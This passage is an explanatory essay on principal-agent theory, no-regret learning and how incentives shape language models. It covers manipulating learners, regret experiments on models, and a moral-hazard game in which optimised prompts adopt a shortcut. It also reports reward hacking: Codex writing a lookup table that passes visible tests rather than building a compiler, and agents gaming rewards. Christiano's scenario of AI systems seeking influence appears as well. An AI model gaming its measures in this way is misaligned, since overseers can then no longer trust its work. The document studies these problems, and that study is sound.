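One such algorithm is exponential weights. In its simplest form, payoffs are 0 or 1, each action starts with a weight of 1, and the weight doubles whenever the action would have paid 1. The algorithm then picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. If action A would have paid three times and action B once, the weights are 8 and 2, and the algorithm picks A 80% of the time. If the weights grow more slowly, the algorithm's regret after n rounds with k actions is at most 2h√(ln k / n) when payoffs lie between 0 and h. For three actions and payoffs up to 1, that is about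 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

The randomness is essential because an opponent who could predict the learner's action could give that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1 in every round. The learner would get no reward, although at least one action would have been rewarded in at least half the rounds.

Nothing in this procedure looks ahead, but a fixed incentive scheme still works on it. In the earlier hidden-action example, effort costs the agent 3 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. With a bonus of 11, effort earns 5.8 per round and no effort earns 5.5. A learner that skips effort in a share s of the rounds therefore has an expected regret of at least 0.3s. Once its regret has fallen to 0.03, it can be skipping effort in no more than a tenth of the rounds. A bonus of 12 doubles the difference in payoff and halves that limit, while a bonus of exactly 10, which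 is enough in the textbook model, gives the learner no reason to favour effort at all. (The payoffs that the algorithm receives must include the cost of effort, or it will have nothing to trade off.)

Swap regret is a stricter measure. Instead of comparing the learner with one fixed action, it asks what the learner would have gained by replacing each action, wherever it was used, with a better one. If f is a rule that assigns a replacement to every action, then

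swap regret = (1/n) × max over f of Σ [uₜ(f(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

A learner with no swap regret also has no ordinary regret, because one possible swap rule replaces every action with the same one. But a learner with no ordinary regret can still have swap regret, which matters a great deal when somebody is trying to exploit the learner.

Hartline calls no regret a lower bound on rationality, since an agent that always makes the best reply has no regret. But this holds only when each round is considered separately. In the earlier example, two petrol stations each earn 5 a week at a high price. Both regret formulas assume that the rival's prices stay fixed, so undercutting appears to earn 8 every week, and an owner who keeps her price high has a regret of 3. In fact the rival would cut prices too, and she would earn 2. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, point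 out that an agent who takes such reactions into account can easily have high regret as usually measured. So regret is a good test of rational conduct only when the agent's actions do not change what it will face later.

### Which equilibria learners reach

The best-known prediction in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently and each makes a best reply to the others. Learning algorithms reach a looser kind of equilibrium, but they cannot reach a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, because under standard assumptions in computer science no efficient method of finding one exists.

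At a junction with traffic lights, one driver sees green when the other sees red, so their choices are not independent. Each driver does best to obey, given what the light shows, which makes this a correlated equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player would rather follow the signals than commit in advance to a single action, but might want to disobey a particular signal after seeing it. Hartline sets out the classic results that the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if all players have vanishing swap regret, and the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria if they have only vanishing ordinary regret. The players need no lights or mediator, because their shared history can coordinate their choices.

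These results concern the record of play as a whole. In an example from Hartline, two players in a version of rock-paper-scissors each respond to the other's last move. They cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever, so they keep changing their moves even though the frequencies match a correlated equilibrium.

In some markets the two sets of equilibria are very different. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) discusses a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer and prices move in fixed steps. In every correlated equilibrium, each seller's profit is at most the margin of a single step, but some coarse correlated equilibria have much higher prices. We therefore cannot conclude that two pricing algorithms will compete just because they have no regret.

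### Exploiting a learner

The predictions so far assume that everyone is learning. Following Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), Hartline also considers a game between a learner and a leader who knows how the learner works. The table gives the leader's payoff first and the learner's second, and e is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

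Suppose the leader commits to playing Up with probability q in every round, and the learner finds its best reply. If q is below 1/2, the reply is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If q is between 1/2 and 1/(1 + e), the reply is Right, and the leader gets 2 − 4q, which is negative. If q is above 1/(1 + e), the reply is Left, and the leader gets 0. The leader would get 2 if the learner played Right against Down, but the learner's best reply to Down is Mid. No commitment therefore earns the leader more than 0.

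The leader can do better by changing its behaviour partway through if the learner is mean-based, meaning that it rarely plays actions whose past average payoff is clearly below the best. Exponential weights is an example. Let e be 0.1, and suppose the leader plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000. These are the totals that each action would have earned the learner:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
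|---|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 rounds of Up | 100 | −1,000 | 0 |
| After 100 rounds of Down | 0 | −900 | 0 |
| After 1,000 rounds of Down | −900 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left at first. Once the leader has switched, Left's total takes 100 rounds to fall to zero, and then Right is ahead. Mid is now the best reply in every round, but its total is so far behind that it catches up only at the very end. For 900 rounds the learner plays Right against Down, and the leader collects 2 each time. That is 1,800 over 2,000 rounds, or 0.9 per round, and it approaches 1 as e gets smaller. (For simplicity, this learner always picks the action with the highest total. Real mean-based learners shift more gradually.)

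A person in the learner's position would probably have noticed the switch within a few rounds. The learner has no regret in the ordinary sense. It earned 100 from Left under Up, lost 100 from Left under Down, and earned nothing from Right, so its total is 0, and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But its swap regret is large, because replacing Right with Mid in the 900 rounds where it played Right would have gained 900, or 0.45 per round.

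This is why a learner with vanishing swap regret resists the scheme. A standard construction of such a learner, due to Blum and Mansour, runs a separate copy of an ordinary algorithm for each action. Each copy gives more weight to rounds in which the learner was more likely to play that copy's action, so the copy for Right has almost no record of the 1,000 rounds of Up. When the learner starts playing Right, Mid immediately begins to outperform Right in that copy's record. The learner soon moves to Mid, and the leader then loses 2 per round.

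The general proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the leader used some mixture of Up and Down. If swap regret is close to zero, Right must have been close to a best reply to that mixture, so the leader could have earned about as much by committing to the mixture from the start. The same is true of every other action, so the leader's average payoff across all rounds cannot be much higher than the payoff from the best commitment.

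How close the leader's payoff stays to what it could earn by committing to a strategy depends on the game. Suppose a learner earns 0.01 by playing Right and 0 by playing Left, while the leader earns 1 if the learner plays Left and 0 otherwise. Committing earns the leader nothing, because the learner's best response is always Right. But a learner with a swap regret of 0.005 per round could play Left half the time, which gives the leader 0.5 per round. The learner's protection therefore takes longer to develop when its mistakes reduce its own payoff slightly and raise the leader's a lot.

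It can also fail with several learners. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) imagine sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows more than any of them, in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*. Even if each seller's algorithm has vanishing swap regret, the owner may gain by changing tactics over time. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, but the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium every round. They also prove that no set of fast algorithms can give the same protection in all games, unless a widely held assumption about computational difficulty is false.

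### Selling to and contracting with a learner

This sort of manipulation first came up in a 2018 pricing study by Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg, in which a seller deals repeatedly with the same buyer. Suppose an item is worth 1 to the buyer in half the rounds and 2 in the other half, and the seller cannot tell which rounds are which. A fixed price of 1 sells every time and a fixed price of 2 sells half the time, so either brings in 1 per round on average. The item's average value to the buyer is 1.5, and Braverman and his co-authors proved that a seller who varies the terms over time can take nearly all of it from a mean-based buyer.

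To do so, the seller may have to get the buyer to pay more than the item is worth, as Camara and colleagues note. An ordinary customer would refuse to pay that price. The learning buyer keeps paying because the same way of bidding did well earlier, much as the learner in the previous game stayed with Right.

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to hidden action. A principal and an agent work together for many rounds, and in each round a task succeeds or fails. The agent is a mean-based learner, and the principal can change the contract at any time. In the paper's example, success is worth 1 to the principal, and she pays the agent a share of it.

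| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

A fixed share of one third is just enough to make action 2 worthwhile, and two thirds is just enough for action 3. Either way the principal keeps 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds. She cannot do better with any other fixed share.

Now suppose the principal pays slightly over two thirds for 600 rounds and then nothing for another 600. In the first half the agent takes action 3, and the principal earns about 200 and the agent about 100. At the switch, actions 2 and 3 each have a total of about 100 in the agent's record. Without pay, action 3 loses 1/2 per round and action 2 loses only 1/6, so the agent switches to action 2 and keeps taking it for the remaining 600 rounds, until action 2's total reaches zero. The principal earns another 300 in those rounds while paying nothing.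 She ends with about 500 and the agent with about nothing.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, for tasks that either succeed or fail, the best contract that changes over time always pays the agent one well-chosen share for part of the time and then nothing. They call it a "free-fall" contract because the agent falls through actions that take less and less effort.

They also prove that in many cases this leaves both sides better off than the best fixed contract would, so it is not always exploitation. An invented example shows how that can happen. Success is worth 100, and the agent can do light work (cost 4, success 40% of the time), medium work (cost 19, success 70%) or heavy work (cost 40, certain success). To induce these levels of work, the principal must give the agent at least 10%, 50% and 70% of the proceeds, which leaves her 36, 35 and 30 per round on average. If she must choose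 one share, she pays 10%, and the agent does light work and gains nothing. If she can change the contract, she might pay 70% for 500 rounds and nothing for the next 200. A mean-based agent does medium work during those 200 unpaid rounds.

| Over 700 rounds | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 25,200 | 0 |
| 70% for 500 rounds, then nothing | 29,000 | 11,200 |

The principal can profit from paying for heavy work earlier because the agent later works 200 rounds unpaid, and heavy work produces much more in total. An agent with vanishing swap regret would not work unpaid for long, so the principal would offer it the 10% contract instead. Here the agent gains from being open to manipulation, though Guruganesh and colleagues stress that in many other cases the agent loses.

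The principal also needs to know when the relationship will end. If it ended after 500 rounds in the invented example, she would have 15,000, less than the 18,000 from the fixed share. Guruganesh and colleagues show that her advantage over the best fixed contract shrinks towards zero as the end date becomes more uncertain.

### Doing without a shared prior

Incentive theory often makes another demanding assumption, that both parties start with the same beliefs about anything uncertain. Camara and colleagues illustrate it with a drug company that designs trials and wants every drug approved, and a regulator that wants to approve only the good ones. Suppose both believe that a third of drugs are good. The regulator then rejects every drug if there is no trial, and approves a third of them if the trial is perfectly accurate.

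The company does best with a trial that recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. Good drugs make up a third of all drugs, and the recommended bad ones make up another third. A recommended drug is as likely to be good as bad, so the regulator may as well approve it, and two thirds of all drugs are approved. But the company can design this trial only if it knows the proportion of good drugs and knows that the regulator believes the same.

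Camara and colleagues replace the shared belief with data. Drugs arrive one after another, and both parties eventually learn how good each one was. The company forecasts how good the next drug will be and designs the trial as though the regulator shared that forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the drugs given a 30% chance of being good turn out to be good. Methods exist for producing such forecasts on any sequence of drugs, even one chosen by an adversary. The trial depends on how past drugs turned out but not on the regulator's past decisions, so the regulator cannot gain by trying to influence later trials, which removes the difficulty with the petrol stations.

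They assume that the regulator has low regret by a particularly strict measure, rather than that it is rational. They use the fable of the tortoise and the hare to show why ordinary swap regret is not enough. A limit of one hour for a mile forces the tortoise to hurry, but the hare can meet it and still take a nap. Similarly, a regulator with inside information could keep its swap regret low while using that information only when it liked the company's earlier choices, so a single early mistake could harm the company for good. Under their stricter measure, counterfactual internal regret, they infer what the regulator knows from how it would have behaved under other policies, and its regret is low only if it uses that knowledge consistently. If this regret vanishes and the regulator knows no more than the company, the company does about as well in the long run as with the best single trial,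 even allowing for how the regulator would have reacted to that trial. The guarantee is weaker if the regulator may know more.

In *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, Collina, Roth and Shao (2023) identify two weaknesses in this scheme. One is that fully calibrated forecasts become impractical when there are many possible states of the world, because the number of forecasts to check grows exponentially and exceeds a million with twenty states. They show that the forecasts need to be right on average only within certain groups of rounds, one for each combination of a policy the principal might choose and a response she would expect. Ten policies and ten responses give a hundred groups.

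The other weakness is that when two actions are almost equally good for the agent, a tiny error in the forecast can change which one it takes, and the choice may matter a great deal to the principal. Camara and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the two parties' interests roughly line up, which is an odd assumption because principal-agent problems arise from conflicting interests. Collina and colleagues have the principal choose "stable" policies, under which every alternative is either clearly worse for the agent or about as good for the principal. In the earlier bonus example, this would mean paying somewhat more than 10. They can always find such policies for contracts that pay a fixed share of the proceeds, but they also give an example of a game in which none exists.

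### Whether language models meet the assumptions

All these results depend on the learner having low regret. A language model might learn in training, from what it reads during a conversation, or not at all.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee low regret, and the earlier example of a policy that picked the better action, B, once in a million episodes shows why. Exponential weights would favour B almost at once, because it uses the payoff each action would have produced. A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took can instead use an algorithm called Exp3. Exp3 tries every action at some minimum rate and divides each payoff by the probability of the action that produced it, so that a rare success counts for more. If it chose between the two actions at random 2% of the time, it would try B at least once in every hundred episodes on average.

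That remedy is no use for text, because the regret bounds for algorithms like Exp3 get worse as the number of actions grows, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token answers. Language models learn anyway because training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. The theorems about regret do not establish how well that works.

A model with fixed parameters that handles each request separately is not a learner. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor of ones and zeros that always gives a one a probability of one third. Someone who relied on it would keep betting on zero no matter how many ones came up. The trick in the manipulation game cannot work on such a model, because it has no record that could become outdated, but a bonus can affect its work only if the prompt mentions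 the bonus.

The remaining possibility is that the prompt contains the history of earlier rounds. Mohri and colleagues ask when a model trained only to predict the next item in a sequence leads to low-regret decisions. If the decision-maker always takes the best action given the prediction, its choices contain no randomness and an opponent can exploit them. Adding a little randomness helps only if the predictions are suitable. One suitable predictor assigns each item a probability close to its frequency so far, and acting on its predictions with some noise is nearly the same as using exponential weights.

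Mohri and colleagues prove that one can alter any predictor that uses the whole history so that it guarantees low regret, with almost no loss of accuracy. The altered version tracks its total regret and switches to the frequency-based predictions if the total gets too high. This is not always possible if the predictor uses only a limited number of recent items, as language models do, because two very different sources can produce the same short stretches of data. A longer window solves the problem. They also trained a small model to keep its regret low on sequences of 1,024 ones and zeros. Its regret approached zero on all eight kinds of sequence they tried, and it matched the original model on the kind that model had learned.

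### Experiments on language models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of existing models, chiefly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*. In each round, the model received the loss from every action in all earlier rounds and gave probabilities for its next choice. The prompt included an instruction to use the history, but did not specify how or mention regret. In most tests, including repeated games between several models, regret per round fell over time, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard no-regret algorithms. The models' explanations of their choices often described adding up or averaging past results and choosing partly at random, which is roughly what those algorithms do.

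Over longer periods they learned more slowly. In tests of 500 rounds with random costs, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with a power between 0.5 and 0.7 for two standard algorithms. Playing ten times as many rounds reduces regret per round by about 30% at GPT-4o's rate and by 60% at a power of 0.6. To keep the prompts short in these long tests, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the total cost of each action. In another test, they found that such summaries could make GPT-4 do much worse than it did with the full history.

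GPT-4 also failed in two simple cases. In one, the researchers waited for its probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier of two actions and 0 to the other. A learner that stays near fifty-fifty loses about 5 per round, and no fixed action could guarantee less. If it gives one action 80%, it loses 8, and its regret never shrinks. In the other case, the low-loss and high-loss actions swapped every round, with some random variation in the losses. GPT-4 had predicted the alternation accurately when it was regular, but with the variation added, its regret showed no reliable sign of shrinking.

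GPT-4 looked for patterns, so it was not simply a mean-based learner. This helped when there was a pattern it could find, but did not protect it against an opponent who adapted to GPT-4's play. If a principal tried a free-fall contract on such a model, the model might stop working as soon as the payments stopped, or it might find some other pattern in them.

More recent models have faced harder tests. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sell configurable products to 24 simulated customers whose tastes they had to discover. The most profitable, Opus 4.6, earned $2,976, less than a third of what a seller with perfect knowledge could have made. Regret is usually measured against the best fixed action, a much less strict standard, so this shortfall does not show that the model had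 high regret by that measure. Two conventional learning algorithms earned $1,426 and $1,023 in the same market, and 12 of the 21 versions and settings of the language models beat both.

Partway through, half the customers changed their tastes without warning. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5, which had improved fastest until then, were among the worst at adjusting. The share of sales they won fell by 19 percentage points on average and did not recover. The manipulation game depends on this kind of slowness to adjust, though here nobody was trying to exploit it.

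A learner's guarantees may also take effect too late to matter. In one experiment, Bichler and colleagues gave a language model summaries of its past profits and had it choose new probabilities for its prices every 25 rounds. Over 2,000 rounds it earned 71% to 72% of the joint profit against each of four standard algorithms, including one with vanishing swap regret, mostly by undercutting them. Such algorithms can need 100,000 to ten million rounds to settle down when they play only each other, so they were still trying out prices when the contest ended.

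Bichler and colleagues then looked for a simple rule to reproduce the language model's choices. The best-fitting rule stayed close to its previous probabilities, favoured prices that had recently been profitable, and was cautious about trying higher ones. This rule does not have vanishing regret, because some sequences of rival prices would make it do badly forever. The model may differ from the rule, but if the two are alike in this respect, the model succeeded because its behaviour suited the opponents it met, not because it was protected against opponents in general.

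When Bichler and colleagues showed the models the full history, including the rival's prices, between 96% and 99% of their written notes discussed the rival, for instance how to avoid a price war. When the models saw only summaries without the rival's prices, 3% to 6% of the notes did. These notes may not reveal what determined a price. But some models that saw the full history declined to cut their price when doing so would have raised their profit immediately, and wrote that the rival would respond by cutting its own prices. Like the petrol station owner, such a model has high regret for a reason that the measure ignores. It can also misjudge its opponent. An algorithm called coin betting, which uses its opponent's price to calculate what every price would have earned, kept its own price just below that of one such model and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds.

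Developers could train models directly for the guarantees. Park and colleagues trained small models to reduce regret, and these models succeeded in both cases where GPT-4 had failed. They also proved that this training can lead a very simple model to a known no-regret algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the proof to swap regret, where the trained model reproduces Blum and Mansour's method. Both proofs cover only single-layer models, while commercial language models have many layers.

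## Moral hazard when the worker has no self-interest

A bonus can steer a low-regret learner even if the learner never reasons about the bonus. But moral hazard arises because effort is a burden to the agent, and it may not be one to a language model. As far as anyone knows, a model does not get tired, and it has nothing else to do with its time.

If c is zero, any bonus satisfies the condition b(pH − pL) ≥ c, even a penny, so effort is worth having whenever success has any value. In the earlier example, the principal had to pay 8 on average for effort that cost the agent 3. With c at zero, the agent's rent (what it earns beyond the least it would accept) falls from 5 to almost nothing.

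Economists also think hidden effort is expensive because pay that depends on results depends partly on luck, and most people dislike risk. A worker who would accept a certain 7 may refuse a four-in-five chance of 10, which averages 8, unless the principal offers more. The more pay depends on results, the more the principal has to add. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises average reward, so it doesn't train a model to prefer a certain 7 to a gamble that averages 8.

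Without these two costs, the textbook trade-off disappears and hidden effort should cause no trouble. Codex still produced a lookup table instead of a compiler. The visible tests did not measure everything the specification required, and that was enough to produce this result without any aversion to effort.

### Several tasks and one measure

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended the hidden-action model, which Holmström had helped develop, to agents with several tasks. Let t1 be the agent's effort on a task the principal can measure and t2 its effort on one she can't. In the simplest version, an hour on either task is equally tiring, so the burden on the agent depends only on the total, t1 + t2. The principal can pay only for t1, and if she pays anything for it, the agent puts every hour into the measured task.

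Suppose a programmer on a flat wage is content to work eight hours a day and will divide them however the client asks. The client can count new features but can't check security, and the program is useless without both, so let its value be the hours spent on features times the hours spent on security. Four hours on each gives a value of 16. A small bonus for each feature moves all eight hours to features, and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus may get the programmer to work ten hours, but all ten would go to features and the value would still be zero, so the client does best here by offering no bonus.

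Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, conclude that improving an AI system only on what people can measure may make it worse at what they can't. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds a general theory of reward hacking on Holmström and Milgrom's result, and treats the AI agent as the party that optimises.

Well-known cases of specification gaming look like the programmer's response. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and so closes its cameras, and a racing-game agent that scores points by going round in circles and never finishes the course. A human cleaner who shut her eyes would save herself work, but the robot has no work to save, and the racing agent keeps moving the whole time.

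So something other than fatigue must make the tasks compete. In a trained model, they compete partly because probabilities add up to one. Each attempt at the compiler task produces one program, so training that makes a lookup table more likely makes other programs less likely. The starting point also matters, because training tends to find the shortcut that the model already produces often enough to be rewarded, whereas people choose the one that takes the least effort.

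Developers often add a cost of their own by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of the usual penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β).

Here is an invented example with three kinds of answer to a programming task.

| Answer | Reward | Original model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
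| Program that fails | 0 | 79% | 56% | 0.3% |
| Honest program that passes half the tests | 0.5 | 20% | 39% | 12% |
| Lookup table that passes them all | 1 | 1% | 5% | 88% |

Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying the reward by five. A weak incentive nearly doubles the share of honest programs, while a strong one replaces most of them with lookup tables. Holmström and Milgrom reached a similar conclusion, with fatigue in the role that the penalty has here. Without the penalty, making the reward smaller would not change which answer was best, because there would be nothing to weigh the reward against.

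The two explanations make different predictions about unmeasured work that doesn't interfere with the measure. A tired programmer whose client pays only for code that passes tests will stop writing helpful comments, because they take time. A model trained on the same tests may keep writing them if they never cause it to fail a test, though the habit could also fade, because the reward doesn't depend on it.

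### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Developers could avoid all this if they could write a reward that covered everything they cared about. Economists have long studied a similar difficulty with contracts, which almost never specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw parallels between the reasons for gaps in contracts and in rewards. In both cases, people fail to think of every situation or decide that covering more of them isn't worth the effort. They leave terms out of a contract when no court could verify them, much as they leave goals out of a reward when nobody knows how to make a machine learn them. People may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate the contract or revise the reward once they know more.

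Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A decorator whose contract says only "paint the front door" will not paint over the letterbox, and a court would not accept the wording as an excuse for doing so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can supply such implied terms itself. This would address the neglect of unmeasured tasks more directly than a better bonus would, but someone still has to train the ability, and the reward used in that training may also have gaps.

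They also describe a human and an AI system with different reward functions as players in a game, each pursuing its own reward. This assumes that the AI system pursues the reward it was given, which Turner disputes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are more careful. They regard AI agents as optimisers but add that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", and they warn economists against simply relabelling the people in existing models as AI. Language models often choose as though they were maximising expected utility, but some work questions whether their preferences are stable. Small departures from the textbook model can also have large effects when many agents interact.

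### A game with stated payoffs

Researchers can test whether models respond to private costs by imposing such costs on them. Malenfant (2026) built the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game for this purpose in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Two agents each choose among several options with visible values. One of each agent's options is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In one example, an agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8.

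Before choosing an option, each agent either answers an easy question, which earns 0.35, or skips it and pays a query cost k to learn which of the other agent's options is unsafe. An agent that queries can then post an anonymous warning. A correct final choice earns 0.15, and the team earns a further 0.50 per agent if both choose correctly. An agent that queries therefore gives up reward mainly to help the other agent.

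To isolate the private incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always did its part. The team then succeeded if the model queried and failed if it didn't. Malenfant also varied the model's share of the team's reward, α, where an equal split is 0.5. With two agents, a share of α is worth 2 × α × 0.50 = α. Querying costs k and forfeits 0.35, so it pays when

α ≥ 0.35 + k.

With k at 0.10, a model that followed its private payoff would start querying once its share passed 0.45. Five models each made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs, and all five almost always correctly identified which action had the higher payoff.

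| Model | Average error in the predicted switching point | Queries when querying was privately losing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Never switched | 70.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Never switched | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Opus's small error is misleading, because it measures only the point where Opus switched. Opus queried 14.8% of the time when querying lowered its payoff by 0.05, but 46.3% of the time across all decisions where querying lost, so it must have queried more often when the loss was larger. Fable queried in 1,366 of 1,395 losing decisions. In a typical explanation, it wrote that querying had a lower payoff but that it would not "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain".

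Fable was much less generous in the full game, without the scripted partner. It queried 56% of the time when queries were free, 27% when they cost 0.10, and never when they cost 0.40. It may have been responding to the cost or to the risk that its partner would not cooperate. At a cost of 0.10 and an equal share, querying is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 90% likely to query too, since (0.35 + 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.9. The 97.9% describes Fable's behavior when the available information shows that its choice alone decides whether the other agent comes to harm.

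A sceptic can object that these payoffs exist only as text. Nobody paid the models, and their parameters stayed the same whatever they chose. The prompt showed both private payoffs, such as 0.50 for answering and 0.45 for querying, so a model could find the switching point by comparing two numbers and following its instructions. Participants in economics experiments also read about their payoffs, but they usually receive the money afterwards.

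The objection is a good one as far as motive is concerned. Malenfant claims only that the error measures how closely a model follows the stated comparison. The models' explanations do not settle the question of motive, because the prompt asked for a one-line rationale with a payoff check and a safety or format check, which may have suggested both considerations. The results still help predict responses. A company that tells its AI agents how it will divide the credit has reason to expect some of them to act on that information and others to put safety first. The experiment gives no reason to expect a response to a share that nobody mentions.

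In another experiment, actual scores shaped behaviour. A method called GEPA showed each model its past episodes with their scores and had it write better instructions for itself. This changed the prompt but not the model's parameters. For Muse, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of querying fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The program that generated the cases always made the most valuable option the unsafe one. No agent's prompt mentioned this, but all three of Muse's optimised prompts told it to use a shortcut: avoid the most valuable option and take the next. Success under these prompts fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the connection between value and safety, and to zero when the least valuable option became the unsafe one. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of cases, respectively.

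A larger bonus for team success would not have prevented this, because agents that used the shortcut earned that bonus too. Under the game's scoring, two agents that use the shortcut and answer their easy questions get 1.0 each, while two that query and warn each other get 0.55. The score depended on the final choices, not on whether anyone had checked them, much as the principal in Holmström and Milgrom's model pays for one task and neglects the other.

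Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, changed the evidence used in optimisation but not the game's payoffs. It groups cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all, and it gives credit for a query only if the query improves the result. With the resulting prompts, Muse always queried and always succeeded in all three versions of the game, but many of its queries were unnecessary. Where the least valuable option was the unsafe one, Muse could have picked the most valuable option without querying, and querying improved on the best alternative in only 7.3% of cases.

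### When the agent is a company

Moral hazard applies literally when the agent is a company that sells a model's output, because the company pays for the computing and keeps what is left of its fee. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a client who sees the quality of the work but not which model the company ran or how many tokens it used. If the client pays by the token, the company gains from long-winded answers and from secretly substituting a cheaper model.

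Sreenivas and Larson have the client pay a share of the work's value instead. They assume that accuracy rises with the number of tokens x and then levels off:

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−r(x − b))).

M is the model's highest possible accuracy, r is how quickly it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it needs before it gets anything right. The company chooses the model and the token budget that maximise its share of the value minus the cost of the tokens.

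They estimated M, r and b for several pairs of models. One pair, tested on competition mathematics, was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and another with 3 billion. They assumed the larger model cost four times as much per token. The following figures come from putting their estimates into the formulas, with money expressed in percentage points of accuracy.

| Company's share | Small model | Larger model |
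|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47% accuracy, profit 10.8 | 68% accuracy, profit 9.4 |
| 50% | 48% accuracy, profit 20.3 | 74% accuracy, profit 23.6 |

At a share of 30%, the company uses the small model, although the client would much prefer the larger one. The company is predicted to switch at 36.7%, which is also the best share for the client to offer and leaves her with about 44.6. If she could see which model the company was using and insist on the larger one, a share of about 23% would be enough, and she would keep about 49. The hidden choice of model therefore leaves her 4.4 worse off.

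Sreenivas and Larson then let a learning algorithm play the company for 2,000 rounds, answering 16 real questions in each. It learned to switch at a share of 40.9%, reasonably close to the prediction. But they had designed its inputs to match the form of their theory's profit function, and for most pairs they had set the larger model's price so that a switch would occur. The experiment therefore supports the calculations but is weak evidence about what real companies do. When three bigger language models made the choices instead, they moved towards the larger Llama as the share rose, but all spent fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

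In theory the client could remove the problem by selling the whole task to the company for a fixed fee. The company would then bear the full cost and get the full benefit of every token. Sreenivas and Larson consider this unrealistic, and it is impossible if the company can never owe the client money. Their contract also depends on mathematics questions with known answers. If the client could check only part of the work, paying by results would encourage the company to concentrate on that part.

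### The dispute over agency rents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which machine learning makes it ever easier to pursue measurable goals. In this future, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, police forces reduce complaints and create a false sense of security, and people gradually lose control of where society is going. Some AI systems may also seek influence for themselves.

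The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is a claim about principals and agents, and that the large literature on the subject does not support it. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and agents who can coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. Hanson suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably not be worse off with more capable advisers. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to explain why.

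The rents may be modest because of what economists assume about the principal. She usually knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it chooses. The contract in the bonus example is safe for her because the agent can only make an effort or not. Many worries about advanced AI concern actions that nobody thought of, and a model that leaves those out can't show that they are harmless. Economists have also paid little attention to agents who understand the situation much better than the principal, and they normally assume that courts can enforce the contract.

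Hanson's defenders can fairly answer that every theory leaves things out, and that some workers have always thought of things their employers hadn't. But these omissions make the literature weak evidence for either side. The size of the rents depends heavily on the details of each economic model, and rents do not include what an agent later does with its gains. Christiano's scenario could result from AI systems accumulating ordinary rents over many years.

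For a worker with no self-interest, rents may be the wrong thing to measure. The lookup table would have been worthless to a client who needed a compiler, but Codex gained nothing from it. Hanson allows for this by distinguishing rents from "agency failure", where the principal simply gets less of what she wants. His comparison with clever human advisers is less reassuring for such a worker, because a human adviser's self-interest causes conflicts but also gives the monarch something to bargain with.

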